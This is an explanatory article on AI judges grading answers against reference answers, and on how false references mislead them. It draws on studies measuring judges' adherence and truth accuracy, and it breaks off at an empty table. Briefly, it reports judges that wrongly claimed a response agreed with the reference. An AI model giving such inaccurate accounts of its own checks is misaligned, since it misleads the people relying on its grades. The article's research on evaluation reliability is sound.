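# AI judges misled by erroneous reference answers

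## What does an AI judge do with a reference answer, and how can that answer be wrong?

An AI judge is a language model that grades answers written by other models. Researchers use judges to score benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models, because judges cost much less than human graders and can grade free text. Developers also use judges in training, where the verdict becomes the reward that the model is trained to maximize. In both uses, the judge often receives the question along with a reference answer, or gold answer, that the makers of the question set consider correct. A benchmark's reference answers make up its answer key.

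Answer keys contain mistakes. When a reference is wrong, a judge may follow it and mark correct answers as wrong, or it may depart from its instructions and rely on its own knowledge. Which it does varies with the model and the question.

### From question to verdict

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) write the grading step as v = LLM(q, r, c), where q is the question, r the reference answer, c the candidate answer being graded, and v the verdict. In practice, a script puts the question to the model under test and stores its reply as the candidate. It then pastes the question, reference and candidate into a fixed prompt containing the grading rules, and sends this to the judge. The judge returns a verdict, sometimes with a few lines of reasoning, and the script adds up the verdicts over all questions to get a score.

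Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, describe the same arrangement for reinforcement learning, with a reward in place of the verdict. Their results also explain why people use a language model for this even when they have a reference answer. VerifyBench has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and at least two people labelled every answer. A rule-based program for comparing mathematical expressions, math-verify, classified 66.95% of the 2,000 answers correctly. GPT-4o reached 93.15% and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B 95.80%. A correct answer can look very different from the reference, for example when it leaves an expression unsimplified or lists the same values in another order. Language models handle such differences better than fixed rules do, although Yan and colleagues traced many of the models' remaining errors to them.

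### Two grading prompts

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, comes with a grading prompt that later papers have reused. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) prints the prompt in full. The judge, a version of ChatGPT, receives the question, a "gold target" and the predicted answer, and replies with one letter, for CORRECT, INCORRECT or NOT_ATTEMPTED.

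All three grades depend on how the candidate answer compares with the reference. A CORRECT answer contains the whole reference and contradicts no part of it. An INCORRECT answer contradicts the reference, even if it hedges. A NOT_ATTEMPTED answer, such as "I don't know", neither gives the reference in full nor contradicts it. Wei and colleagues use the example of a question asking which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference is Wout Weghorst, so "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" counts as INCORRECT. The prompt has no instructions for handling a reference that might be false, and it does not forbid the judge to use its own knowledge. Only the definitions of the grades require the judge to follow the reference.

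For numbers, an answer must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference is "120k", 115k and 124k pass and 113k fails. One of the prompt's own examples breaks this rule by passing an answer of 1.75 for a reference height of 1.73 m. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that approximate numbers were among the answers that confused the judge. They had it grade each answer ten times at a high sampling temperature, then read the cases where its verdicts disagreed most. In their revised benchmark, they dropped the rule and wrote an acceptable range into the reference. For the longitude of Lilongwe, 33.7738, anything between 33.7586 and 33.8022 counts.

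Wei and colleagues checked the judge's accuracy only informally. They read 300 graded answers, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades. Later papers still use their template. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) used it with GPT-5-mini as the judge, and *Cortex* (2026) has a shortened version with the same three grades and the same "gold target".

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is more explicit about how the judge should treat the reference. The benchmark has 2,500 expert-written questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini judges the responses. The prompt describes the reference as the "precise and unambiguous" correct answer. The judge first extracts the final answer from the candidate's response, then explains whether it matches the reference, then writes "yes" or "no". The prompt instructs the judge not to comment on the background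 of the problem, attempt a solution or argue for any answer other than the reference. A numerical answer may differ by a small margin, but any other inconsistency or ambiguity means "no". Only the extracted answer counts, so sound working cannot make up for an answer that doesn't match the reference.

The prompt's wording implies more certainty than the review of the answers supports. Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, and relied on a later bug bounty and audits to find major errors.

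Neither prompt gives the judge a way to flag a reference, meaning to report separately from the verdict that it may be wrong. The Humanity's Last Exam prompt has a field for reasoning, but the ban on arguing for another answer applies there too. A judge that detects a false reference can therefore either follow it or overrule it by giving a verdict against it.

### Why judges get a reference

An AI judge with a reference answer can compare a response against it, which is usually easier than working out the right answer itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that judges such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B agreed much less with human graders on questions the judges had themselves answered wrongly. Giving the judges a reference written by a human expert closed most of that gap.

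Yan and colleagues measured how much a reference answer helps by running twelve judges on VerifyBench with and without it in the prompt. They report that accuracy falls by about 5 to 18% without the reference, a figure that Zhang and Martinez (2025, revised 2026) repeat as 5 to 18 percentage points in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. The individual results vary slightly more. Qwen3-32B fell from 95.80% to 78.90%, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 83.25% to 75.00%, and Qwen3-1.7B had the largest loss, at 19 points. The smallest judge, Llama 3.2 1B, gained 0.35 points without the reference, but both its scores were below the 50% expected from guessing. All twelve judges are open-weight Llama and Qwen models from 2024 and 2025.

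Zhang and Martinez repeated the comparison with seven open-weight judges, including two newer than the benchmark (Qwen3.5-9B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4). They also sampled 100 items from VerifyBench-Hard, a companion set that Yan and colleagues built from answers on which strong judges had disagreed. Without the reference answer, all seven judges accepted incorrect answers in that sample at least as often as correct ones.

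The human labels in VerifyBench record whether an answer agrees with the reference. If a reference were false, a judge that solved the problem correctly without seeing the reference would be marked wrong. The 5 to 18 points therefore measure how much a reference helps when it is assumed to be true.

### A false reference, worked through

MT-Bench, a widely used set of two-turn conversational questions, contains this one: what is the area of the triangle with vertices (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3)? GPT-4 wrote the reference answer. It starts from the correct formula, which gives the area of a triangle from the coordinates of its corners:

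Area = ½ · |x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)|

With the three points filled in, the expression between the bars is 0·(1 − 3) + (−1)·(3 − 0) + 3·(0 − 1). The middle term is −3, but the reference has +3, which makes the sum 0 + 3 − 3 = 0 and leads to the wrong conclusion that the three points lie on a line and form no triangle. With the correct sign, the sum is 0 − 3 − 3 = −6 and the area is 3. The side lengths give the same result, since the sides that meet at (0, 0) are perpendicular and half the product of their lengths, √2 and 3√2, is 3. Krumdick and colleagues print this reference, one of several they had to fix, beside their corrected version.

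Suppose a candidate answers 3 and the judge grades it against the uncorrected reference, which is 0. Under the SimpleQA rules, the grade is INCORRECT because 3 contradicts the reference. Under the rules of Humanity's Last Exam, the verdict is "no" because 3 is outside any small margin around 0. To accept the answer, the judge would have to redo the calculation, which Phan and colleagues explicitly forbid. A candidate that makes the same sign error as the reference and answers 0 passes under both sets of rules.

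### Adherence and truth accuracy

A fully obedient judge always treats the reference as true and never uses its parametric knowledge, which is the information it learned in training rather than from its prompt. If it also compares without error, the reference and the candidate alone determine its verdict. The table uses the triangle, whose true area is 3.

| Reference | Candidate | Verdict of a fully obedient judge | Does the verdict fit the facts? |
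|---|---|---|---|
| Right (3) | Right (3) | Correct | Yes |
| Right (3) | Wrong (0) | Incorrect | Yes |
| Wrong (0) | Right (3) | Incorrect | No: false negative |
| Wrong (0) | Wrong | Correct if the candidate is also 0; incorrect if it is, say, 6 | No for 0: false positive. Yes for 6 |

A false negative is a correct candidate answer that the judge grades as incorrect, and a false positive is an incorrect candidate answer that it grades as correct. The last row has two outcomes because a wrong candidate answer may or may not share the reference's error. For example, someone who forgets to halve the 6 in the triangle formula gets a wrong answer that also differs from the wrong reference. The obedient judge is right to reject this answer, but does so only because it doesn't match the reference.

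A judge can therefore be measured in two ways. Adherence is the share of its verdicts that are right assuming the reference is true. Truth accuracy is the share that are right given the actual facts. The two are equal when every reference is true and complete, but they can differ when a reference is false, so a researcher who reports "accuracy" then needs to say which one is meant.

How much a judge's agreement with the reference (adherence) differs from its agreement with the facts (truth accuracy) depends on the candidate answers. Lee and colleagues pair each question with either its original reference or a deliberately false one, and they use candidates that match one or the other. They count a verdict as right when it agrees with the supplied reference, so their accuracy score measures adherence. Suppose the original references are all true. A judge that ignores the reference and always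 grades correctly by the facts would score 100% with the original references and 0% with the false ones, because it would accept every candidate that matches the facts and reject every candidate that matches the false reference. A judge that always follows the reference would score 100% with both, but its truth accuracy with the false references would be 0%. With false references in this design, any gain on one measure is therefore an equal loss on the other. The conflict is milder in ordinary grading, where some candidates give a third answer that is wrong by either standard.

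Suppose a judge that always follows the reference answer grades one answer to each of 100 questions, and ten of the references are false. On the other 90 questions it makes no mistakes, accepting 53 correct answers and rejecting 37 incorrect ones. Of the ten answers graded against false references, seven are correct, and the judge rejects them all. Two repeat the error in the reference and are accepted, and one makes a different error and is rejected. The judge has produced seven false negatives and two false positives, so its adherence is 100% but its truth accuracy is 91%.

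Researchers often report agreement between a judge and a human grader as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means chance level. An expert who checks the facts accepts 60 of 100 answers, the judge accepts 55, and the two agree on 91. If both gave verdicts at random in these proportions, they would agree on 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.51 of the answers. Kappa is then (0.91 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.82. The correction matters because a judge that accepted every answer would agree with the expert on 60 of the 100 and still have a kappa of 0.

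What a judge's agreement with a human grader shows depends on what the human graded from. A person who graded the same 100 answers with the same faulty key, and trusted it, would agree with the judge every time, for a kappa of 1. Such agreement is evidence only that the judge follows the key. Zhang and Martinez define a judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates against the VerifyBench labels, and thus against the reference, so these rates have the same limit.

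### Kinds of reference error

A false reference, such as the area of 0, states something untrue. An incomplete reference is true but omits part of the full answer or another equally correct answer. For example, Wei and colleagues found a question asking when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, and it was shown there in both 2014 and 2015. An outdated reference was true when it was written but no longer is. To reduce this risk, Wei and colleagues required questions like the one about Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* to specify a season. A reference can also belong to an ill-posed question, which has no single answer, such as one that asks for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying.

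These kinds are not always clearly distinct. Haas and colleagues corrected dates that were more or less specific than the question required, and a judge could treat such a mismatch as a contradiction or accept it. Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a reference is false. Wei and colleagues mention that History.com and Wikipedia disagree on the date Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. In such cases, Haas and colleagues compared the original sources with the results of search-equipped models, corrected the reference where they could, and removed questions whose sources pointed to more than one answer.

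## How much worse do judges grade when the reference is wrong?

In *No Free Labels* (first posted in March 2025, revised in April 2026), Krumdick and colleagues had five judges grade the same responses with different references in the prompt, then compared the verdicts with human labels. When the references were false, the judges' agreement with the labels was less than half what it was with no reference.

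### The questions and the human labels

The researchers needed questions with clearly right or wrong answers, and references they could trust. Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 of the 200 questions, all on business and finance, with a full worked answer for each. Each question and answer took about an hour to write and check. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a set of accounts, and the worked answer in the reference is an expense of $7,875 for the year.

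The other 40 questions are the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, where the triangle question comes from. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's default references for these parts. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 references and found that 15, or 37.5%, either gave a wrong answer or reached the right one by invalid reasoning. They corrected these by hand before the experiment, so they did not measure how judges grade with the original errors.

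Six models from 2024 each answered all 200 questions: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, Yi 1.5 34B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Three people labelled each of the 1,200 responses "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure", using "incorrect" if even one step was wrong. All three gave the same definite label to 54% of the responses. The researchers dropped the 14% without a clear verdict, which left 1,036.

The annotators saw the human expert reference and were instructed to grade as if it were correct, reporting any error in a notes field. This gives a small advantage to a judge that compares the response with the same reference.

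The judges were the same models except Gemma 2 2B, which could not keep to the output format. In single grading, a judge receives one response and marks it correct or incorrect. In pairwise grading, it receives a correct and an incorrect response to the same question and must pick the correct one. Each judge graded all 604 pairs in both orders, and a choice that changed with the order counted as a tie. To reduce random variation, the researchers sampled every verdict five times and took the majority.

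### Five kinds of reference

Krumdick and colleagues tested judges under five conditions: with the human reference, an answer the judge had written itself, a random reference from another question, a wrong reference, or no reference. People made the wrong references by editing the human ones, keeping the style but changing a fact or a step so that the final answer became false. One edited reference swaps the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account. Whenever the researchers included a reference in the prompt, they also told the judge that "the reference answer is always correct".

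The main comparison covers only the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, about 139 of the 200. The researchers could then add human-verified correct GPT-4o answers as references, which let them separate the effect of a reference's correctness from that of its author. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the human labels and the verdicts of all five judges.

| Reference | What the judge receives | Kappa |
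|---|---|---|
| Human | A checked answer written by a person | 0.69 ± 0.06 |
| Verified GPT-4o | A GPT-4o answer that people confirmed as correct | 0.61 ± 0.07 |
| Random | The reference for a different question | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| None | Only the question and the response | 0.46 ± 0.08 |
| Wrong | The human reference, edited to give a false answer | 0.21 ± 0.06 |

The gap between grading with a wrong reference and grading with none is much larger than the uncertainty in either figure. The intervals for the human and the verified GPT-4o references overlap, and Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a reference's correctness matters more than whether a person wrote it. They recommend at least having people verify model-written references.

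The paper also splits these results into two groups, apparently by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. On the questions it could answer, kappa was 0.56 with no reference and 0.22 with a wrong one. On the questions it couldn't, kappa was already low with no reference, at 0.22, and barely changed with a wrong one, at 0.24. Wrong references therefore lowered kappa only where the judge would otherwise have graded fairly well.

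### Why correct answers suffer most

A reference with one altered step does more harm than a reference answer to a different question, probably because the irrelevant reference has no bearing on the question being graded. A worked answer about lease accounting neither supports nor contradicts any area for a triangle, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge, much as it would with no reference. If the judges had followed the prompt literally, they would have rejected every response that didn't match the random reference, and kappa would have been about 0. It was 0.50, so they mostly disregarded the irrelevant text even though the prompt labeled it correct.

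The judge has no such obvious reason to disregard an edited reference, because it is on topic, reads like an expert's work and agrees with a correct response on most points. It differs in the final answer, which decides the verdict.

Judges given wrong references mostly err by rejecting correct responses. In single grading, Krumdick and colleagues found a high false-negative rate and a low false-positive rate with wrong references, but not with random ones. A judge that always followed the reference would err in the same way, because an incorrect response rarely contains the same error as the reference.

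A judge with a kappa of 0.21 can be rejecting most of the correct responses. Suppose that 60 of 100 responses are correct and the judge rejects all 40 incorrect ones. If it also rejects 45 of the correct ones, it agrees with the human labels on 55 responses, compared with 43 expected by chance. Kappa is then (0.55 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43), or 0.21. If the judge wrongly rejected 16 responses instead of 45, kappa would be 0.69, the value for human references.

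A judge that always followed the false references and made no mistakes would reject nearly every response and have a kappa close to 0. The judges had a higher kappa because they accepted some correct responses anyway. Krumdick and colleagues read these verdicts and found that most came from faulty reasoning, such as a claim that the response agreed with the reference when it did not, so much of the remaining agreement with the human labels was accidental. In a few cases, GPT-4o identified the reference as false and overruled it.

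### References that judges write themselves

People deliberately put errors in the wrong references. The references that the judges wrote themselves contain natural errors, because each judge answered some questions incorrectly. These references also resemble ones used in practice, since a common shortcut for developers without an answer key is to have a strong model write one.

When GPT-4o had answered the question correctly, its kappa in pairwise grading was 0.86 with its own answer as the reference, compared with 0.78 with no reference and 0.92 with a human reference. When its answer was wrong, kappa with that answer as the reference fell to 0.16. The next table shows results for all five judges on the questions that each had answered incorrectly.

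| Task and reference | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Phi-4 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Yi 1.5 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, none | 0.30 ± 0.09 | 0.39 ± 0.06 | −0.08 ± 0.09 | 0.21 ± 0.07 | 0.13 ± 0.09 |
| Pairwise, own | 0.16 ± 0.08 | 0.35 ± 0.07 | −0.08 ± 0.10 | 0.14 ± 0.07 | 0.02 ± 0.09 |
| Pairwise, human | 0.83 ± 0.06 | 0.92 ± 0.03 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.63 ± 0.06 | 0.56 ± 0.08 |
| Single, none | 0.16 ± 0.14 | 0.13 ± 0.06 | 0.03 ± 0.05 | 0.08 ± 0.07 | 0.18 ± 0.09 |
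| Single, own | 0.13 ± 0.14 | 0.23 ± 0.10 | 0.02 ± 0.12 | 0.21 ± 0.10 | 0.14 ± 0.10 |
| Single, human | 0.81 ± 0.13 | 0.69 ± 0.09 | 0.56 ± 0.12 | 0.56 ± 0.08 | 0.65 ± 0.08 |

There is only weak evidence that judges grade worse with their own false reference than with none. In pairwise grading, four of the five judges did somewhat worse with it and Phi-4 did equally badly either way, but the intervals overlap for every judge. In single grading, false references did no consistent harm, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B did better with their own false answers than with no reference. A correct human reference makes a large difference to every judge in both tasks.

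This fits the earlier finding that a false reference does the most damage on questions the judge can answer correctly. A judge that answers a question incorrectly will often make the same error when it grades without a reference, so using its own wrong answer as the reference adds little further error. The edited references did more harm because they could contradict correct answers that the judge would have given on its own.

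Pairwise grading may show more harm because some incorrect responses may come from the same source as the false reference. A false reference misleads the judge only when the incorrect response resembles it, because otherwise it gives the judge no reason to prefer either response. Krumdick and colleagues describe the self-written references as the judge's own responses to the questions, so in some pairs the incorrect response may be the same text as the reference.

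Self-written references also shift errors toward false positives. Taken together, the judges accepted incorrect responses more often when they had written the responses themselves than when another model had. The difference appeared with every kind of reference but was especially large with a self-written reference or none. A model is likely to repeat its own error in its responses, whereas an error invented by a human editor rarely appears in them. A judge that uses the model's error as the standard then accepts incorrect responses that repeat it.

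The average over all questions can hide these problems. In single grading, self-written references raised overall kappa for four of the five judges, and Phi-4's rose from 0.27 to 0.47. Yet Phi-4 did not improve on the questions it had answered correctly or on those it had answered incorrectly. A plausible explanation is that it rejected most responses to hard questions when its own wrong answer was the reference. Many of those rejections would have been right because most responses to hard questions are incorrect, but they show little about whether the judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

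*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with eleven judges, including Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Medium 3. When the judges used their own answers as references, the correlation between answering a question correctly and grading responses to it correctly rose by 0.35 on average.

### Small samples and older judges

GPT-4o answered only about 61 of the 200 questions incorrectly, and some responses to those questions were excluded because the annotators disagreed, so its intervals in single grading are as wide as ±0.14. Of the 1,036 graded responses, 808 are to finance questions and the rest are to mathematics and reasoning questions. The results may therefore not apply to short factual questions, where the reference is often just a name or a date.

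Kappa also depends on how many of the responses are correct, so it is safer to compare references on the same group of questions than to compare values from different groups. With human references in single grading, GPT-4o has a kappa of 0.59 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.81 on the others, which would suggest that it grades better on questions it got wrong. But its F1, another measure of grading accuracy that Krumdick and colleagues report, is almost the same for both groups, at 0.86 and 0.84.

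The researchers repeated single grading with a second prompt and found similar results, but they report this check only for human, self-written and missing references. The results for wrong references come from prompts that describe the reference as always correct. Judges might grade better with a prompt that says the reference could be wrong.

All five judges date from 2024. A newer judge can probably answer more of the questions, so it should grade better without a reference, but a false reference would also contradict its knowledge more often. These results cannot show whether it would then grade by its own knowledge or by the reference. Krumdick and colleagues have published the responses with their human labels, so others can test new judges on them without paying for new annotation.

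### How far a reference can move a verdict

More recent work, mostly on correct references, confirms that references strongly influence verdicts. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) first tested what their judges knew about the task, then ran them with and without the reference in the prompt and varied its position. In three languages, judges without a reference tended to accept incorrect answers. Adding the reference flipped up to 85% of verdicts, depending on the setting, and a comparison with a sample of human annotations showed that the changes were generally improvements.

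Other experiments have found the same leniency. Without references, all eleven of Lin and colleagues' judges overestimated the share of correct answers, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average across the datasets but by only 1 to 7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that nearly all the judges could solve. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that the ratings of twelve judges clustered near the top of the scale, since most responses look good when a judge has nothing to compare them with.

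A reference gives a lenient judge a reason to reject answers. This helps it catch wrong answers when the reference is correct, but an incorrect reference leads it to reject correct answers, which would explain why false negatives dominate in Krumdick and colleagues' results.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures this effect more precisely. On 500 pairs of answers, a judge with a reference reached a balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers) of 0.919, compared with 0.645 when the prompt contained neither a reference nor background knowledge. With the reference, it wrongly faulted only 4.4% of the correct answers. The paper notes that part of this success is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference and the judge only has to notice the match. When the reference is false, a correct answer no longer matches it.

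A false reference wouldn't necessarily flip 85% of verdicts too. Unlike a true reference, it contradicts the judge's knowledge on questions the judge can answer correctly, and Lee and colleagues found that this conflict made verdicts unreliable. On questions the judge can't answer, it lacks the knowledge to contradict a false reference, so a false reference could have nearly the same effect as a true one.

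Kranti and Vajjala advise researchers who plan to use a judge without references to calibrate it first on a sample with references. This works only if someone has verified those references. If some are wrong, a judge that correctly accepts an answer that contradicts them will appear too lenient, and the researcher may replace it with a judge that repeats the errors in the references.

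## When does a judge obey a wrong reference, and when does it overrule it?

The judges in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment usually followed a false reference. But in January 2026, Lee and colleagues reported that judges often reject an answer that exactly matches the reference because it conflicts with their own knowledge. On science questions, GPT-4o's adherence was 98.5% with the original references and 49.8% with false ones. Both results can hold because the experiments used different kinds of false reference, and a judge tends to follow a plausible one and resist an absurd one.

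### Swapping the references

Lee and colleagues took their questions from four public sets. They sampled 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, which contains questions people typed into Google, PopQA, which has short questions about people and creative works, and SciQ, which has school science questions. They also used 452 questions from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change at different speeds.

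The false references were of two main types. A random swap replaces the reference with the answer to another question from the same set, matched by type, such as a person for a person or a number for a number. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a false answer that someone might give by mistake. One question about goalkeepers has Gianluigi Buffon as its original reference. The random swap was Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, and the plausible swap was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

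The researchers also tested all thirteen judges on the false references and kept only the references that no judge rated correct. Even a plausible swap therefore contradicted an answer that the judge could give when prompted directly.

GPT-4o then wrote two candidate answers to each question, one giving the original answer and the other giving the swapped one. For a question about what Iceland is made of, the original answer is volcanoes and the swapped one is glaciers. Pairing each candidate with each reference gives four combinations. Adherence with each reference is the average over the two candidates. The authors checked the swaps and the candidates by hand.

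The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, three Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and seven Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion. Two of the Qwen models are "thinking" versions, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. All thirteen date from 2024 or 2025. They received the SimpleQA grading prompt, which does not forbid judges from using their own knowledge.

### How far adherence fell

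The table gives adherence in percent for nine of the judges, first with the original references and then with the false ones.

| Judge | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.5 → 59.2 | 96.9 → 83.9 | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.3 → 71.1 | 98.3 → 87.3 | 97.8 → 56.7 | 98.7 → 82.3 |
| GPT-5 | 98.4 → 95.7 | 99.5 → 98.3 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |
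| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.6 → 64.2 | 96.3 → 92.8 | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.9 → 69.8 | 91.6 → 86.4 | 92.7 → 35.1 | 84.7 → 69.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.2 → 74.5 | 95.2 → 91.8 | 99.1 → 54.7 | 93.6 → 77.2 |
| Qwen3 4B thinking | 98.1 → 83.5 | 96.9 → 95.0 | 98.3 → 58.3 | 97.3 → 86.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.5 → 69.7 | 95.7 → 89.9 | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen3 30B thinking | 98.7 → 91.5 | 98.7 → 96.6 | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |

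A judge that rejected every answer would have an adherence of 50%. GPT-4o came close to doing this on SciQ with random swaps, rejecting 85.5% of candidates with the true answer and 86.0% of those with the false answer. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B fell well below 50%, so most of their verdicts went against the reference. GPT-5's adherence hardly changed.

The drops were smaller on the other two question sets. With random swaps, GPT-4o's adherence fell to 70.9% on PopQA and 64.3% on FreshQA, while GPT-5 stayed above 95% on both.

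### The same results measured against the facts

Lee and colleagues count every departure from the reference as a failure of the judge. Their figures also show how often the judge's verdicts are correct. When the reference is false, that percentage is 100 minus adherence, assuming the original references are true.

On NQ-Open with random swaps, GPT-5 rejected the true answer 92.6% of the time and accepted the false answer 98.7% of the time. Its verdict therefore fitted the facts for 7.4% of the true answers and 1.3% of the false ones. GPT-4o rejected the true answer 91.7% of the time but accepted the false one only 26.8% of the time:

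GPT-5: (7.4 + 1.3) / 2 ≈ 4%

GPT-4o: (8.3 + 73.2) / 2 ≈ 41%

The next table repeats this calculation for other judges, all on NQ-Open with random swaps. Adherence and truth accuracy are rounded averages of the two pairings.

| Judge | Rejects the true answer | Accepts the false answer | Adherence | Truth accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 98.7% | 96% | 4% |
| Qwen3 30B thinking | 83.6% | 98.2% | 91% | 9% |
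| Qwen3 4B thinking | 70.7% | 96.2% | 83% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.8% | 50.3% | 71% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.6% | 74.9% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.1% | 54.3% | 64% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 26.8% | 59% | 41% |

Of all thirteen judges, GPT-5 has the highest adherence to its grading instructions here and the lowest truth accuracy, so false references mislead it most.

GPT-4o scored much better, at 41%, but nearly all of that came from rejecting the false answer. It rejected the true answer almost as often as GPT-5 did. It behaved as if a candidate answer had to both match the reference and be true, which is impossible when the reference is false.

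This matters because in ordinary grading few wrong answers will repeat an arbitrary error in the reference. Suppose 100 candidate answers are graded against references like these. Assume that 60 are correct and that both judges reject the other 40, which match neither the correct answer nor the reference. At the rates above, GPT-5 accepts about four of the 60 correct answers and GPT-4o about five. Their truth accuracies are then 44% and 45%, so the large difference between the judges almost disappears.

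Other judges departed from the reference in different ways. On SciQ with random swaps, Qwen3 4B thinking accepted 92.7% of the false answers, in line with the reference, but also accepted 76.0% of the true ones. Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 76.9% of the true answers and rejected 52.9% of the false ones, which is closer to using its own knowledge to overrule the reference. Some of that may be leniency, since it also accepted 14.5% of the false answers when given the original reference.

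The truth-accuracy figures assume that the original references are true, but some may be false or outdated. GPT-4o's own answer disagreed with the original reference on 327 of the 1,000 NQ-Open questions, and GPT-5's did on 351, though many of these disagreements are probably due to the model's mistake or a difference in wording. If the original reference is false too, both candidates are wrong and the judge should reject both. If the original were false for one question in ten, and the judges graded those questions like the rest, GPT-5's truth accuracy would be about 9% and GPT-4o's about 45%. Of the judges in the table, GPT-5 would still have the lowest truth accuracy and GPT-4o the highest.

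### Absurd references, famous names and stable facts

In every comparison in the first table, judges followed plausible swaps more than random ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that random swaps conflict more sharply with the judge's knowledge. A judge can reject Joyce John II as the answer to a question about goalkeepers just by recognizing that he isn't one, but rejecting Jens Lehmann requires identifying which goalkeeper the question is about.

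This may also explain the differences between question sets. PopQA consists largely of "who" questions, and another person's name still makes sense as an answer, so adherence fell less. Adherence fell most on SciQ, which Lee and colleagues attribute to precise, unchanging scientific facts that models know well.

The matching by type may also have contributed. The researchers' labels cover people, places, dates, quantities and similar categories, but an ordinary noun such as "volcanoes" has no label. Almost all the SciQ questions stayed in the random-swap test, so many of their references were probably replaced from the general pool of unlabelled answers. The name of an organ could then replace the name of a chemical process, which is a more absurd error than naming the wrong film director. However, SciQ also had the largest falls for most judges with plausible swaps, so the matching can't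 be the whole explanation.

In another test, the researchers replaced names with those of the 50 most popular or the 50 least popular people in PopQA, ranked by views of their Wikipedia pages. Every judge was less likely to accept the wrong reference when the substituted name was famous. In one swap, Dwayne Johnson replaced John Hurt as the actor who played the Elephant Man. A model has enough information about Johnson to detect the error. In one of the obscure swaps, Jeong Ji-u became the father of the Malaysian politician Ramkarpal Singh. A model may have no information about Jeong, so it has less basis for rejecting the reference.

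Judges also resisted false references less on FreshQA questions whose answers change quickly than on those whose answers never change. On the fast-changing questions, their grades agreed with the false references almost as consistently as with the originals. Lee and colleagues think that judges know changing facts less well and so defer to the prompt.

Research on question answering suggests the opposite. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, reports that models were harder to persuade with contradicting text when the fact was changeable or disputed. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted resistance more consistently than its popularity did. The effect of stability is less certain than the effect of absurdity, because the two results come from different tasks and measures, and FreshQA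 has only 452 questions to divide among its three speeds of change.

Lee and colleagues also ran a control to check that conflict with the judge's knowledge causes the drop. For each judge, they took the questions where its own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the new reference. For example, on a question asking for the word that means separation of church and state, GPT-4o's answer, "secularism", replaced the original reference, "separationism". On NQ-Open, adherence was nearly the same with both references. Judges can therefore carry out the comparison, and changing the reference doesn't reduce adherence much if the new one matches their own answer.

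The control also suggests that disagreement alone isn't enough to make a judge overrule a reference. On these questions, the original reference contradicts the judge's answer, yet the judge followed it about as well as it followed its own answer. The judge probably found the questions hard, or they had more than one acceptable answer, so it had no firm grounds for rejecting the original reference. A judge seems to overrule a reference when it is confident that the reference is wrong.

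Errors in real answer keys are probably more like the plausible swaps. People who write keys are likely to slip in a calculation, like the sign error in the triangle question, or to confuse two similar names or dates. This is an inference, because Lee and colleagues tested only artificial errors, and there are exceptions. If the rows of a file are misaligned, for example, each question gets another question's answer, much as in a random swap. But if most errors are plausible, judges will mostly obey them. With plausible swaps on NQ-Open, GPT-4o accepted only 3.4% of the true answers and GPT-5 accepted 3.0%.

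### What prompting changes

Lee and colleagues tried several grading prompts to make GPT-4o follow the reference. They report the gap in percentage points, calculated as adherence with the original references minus adherence with the false ones. A gap of 0 means the judge follows both equally well.

| Prompt for GPT-4o | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
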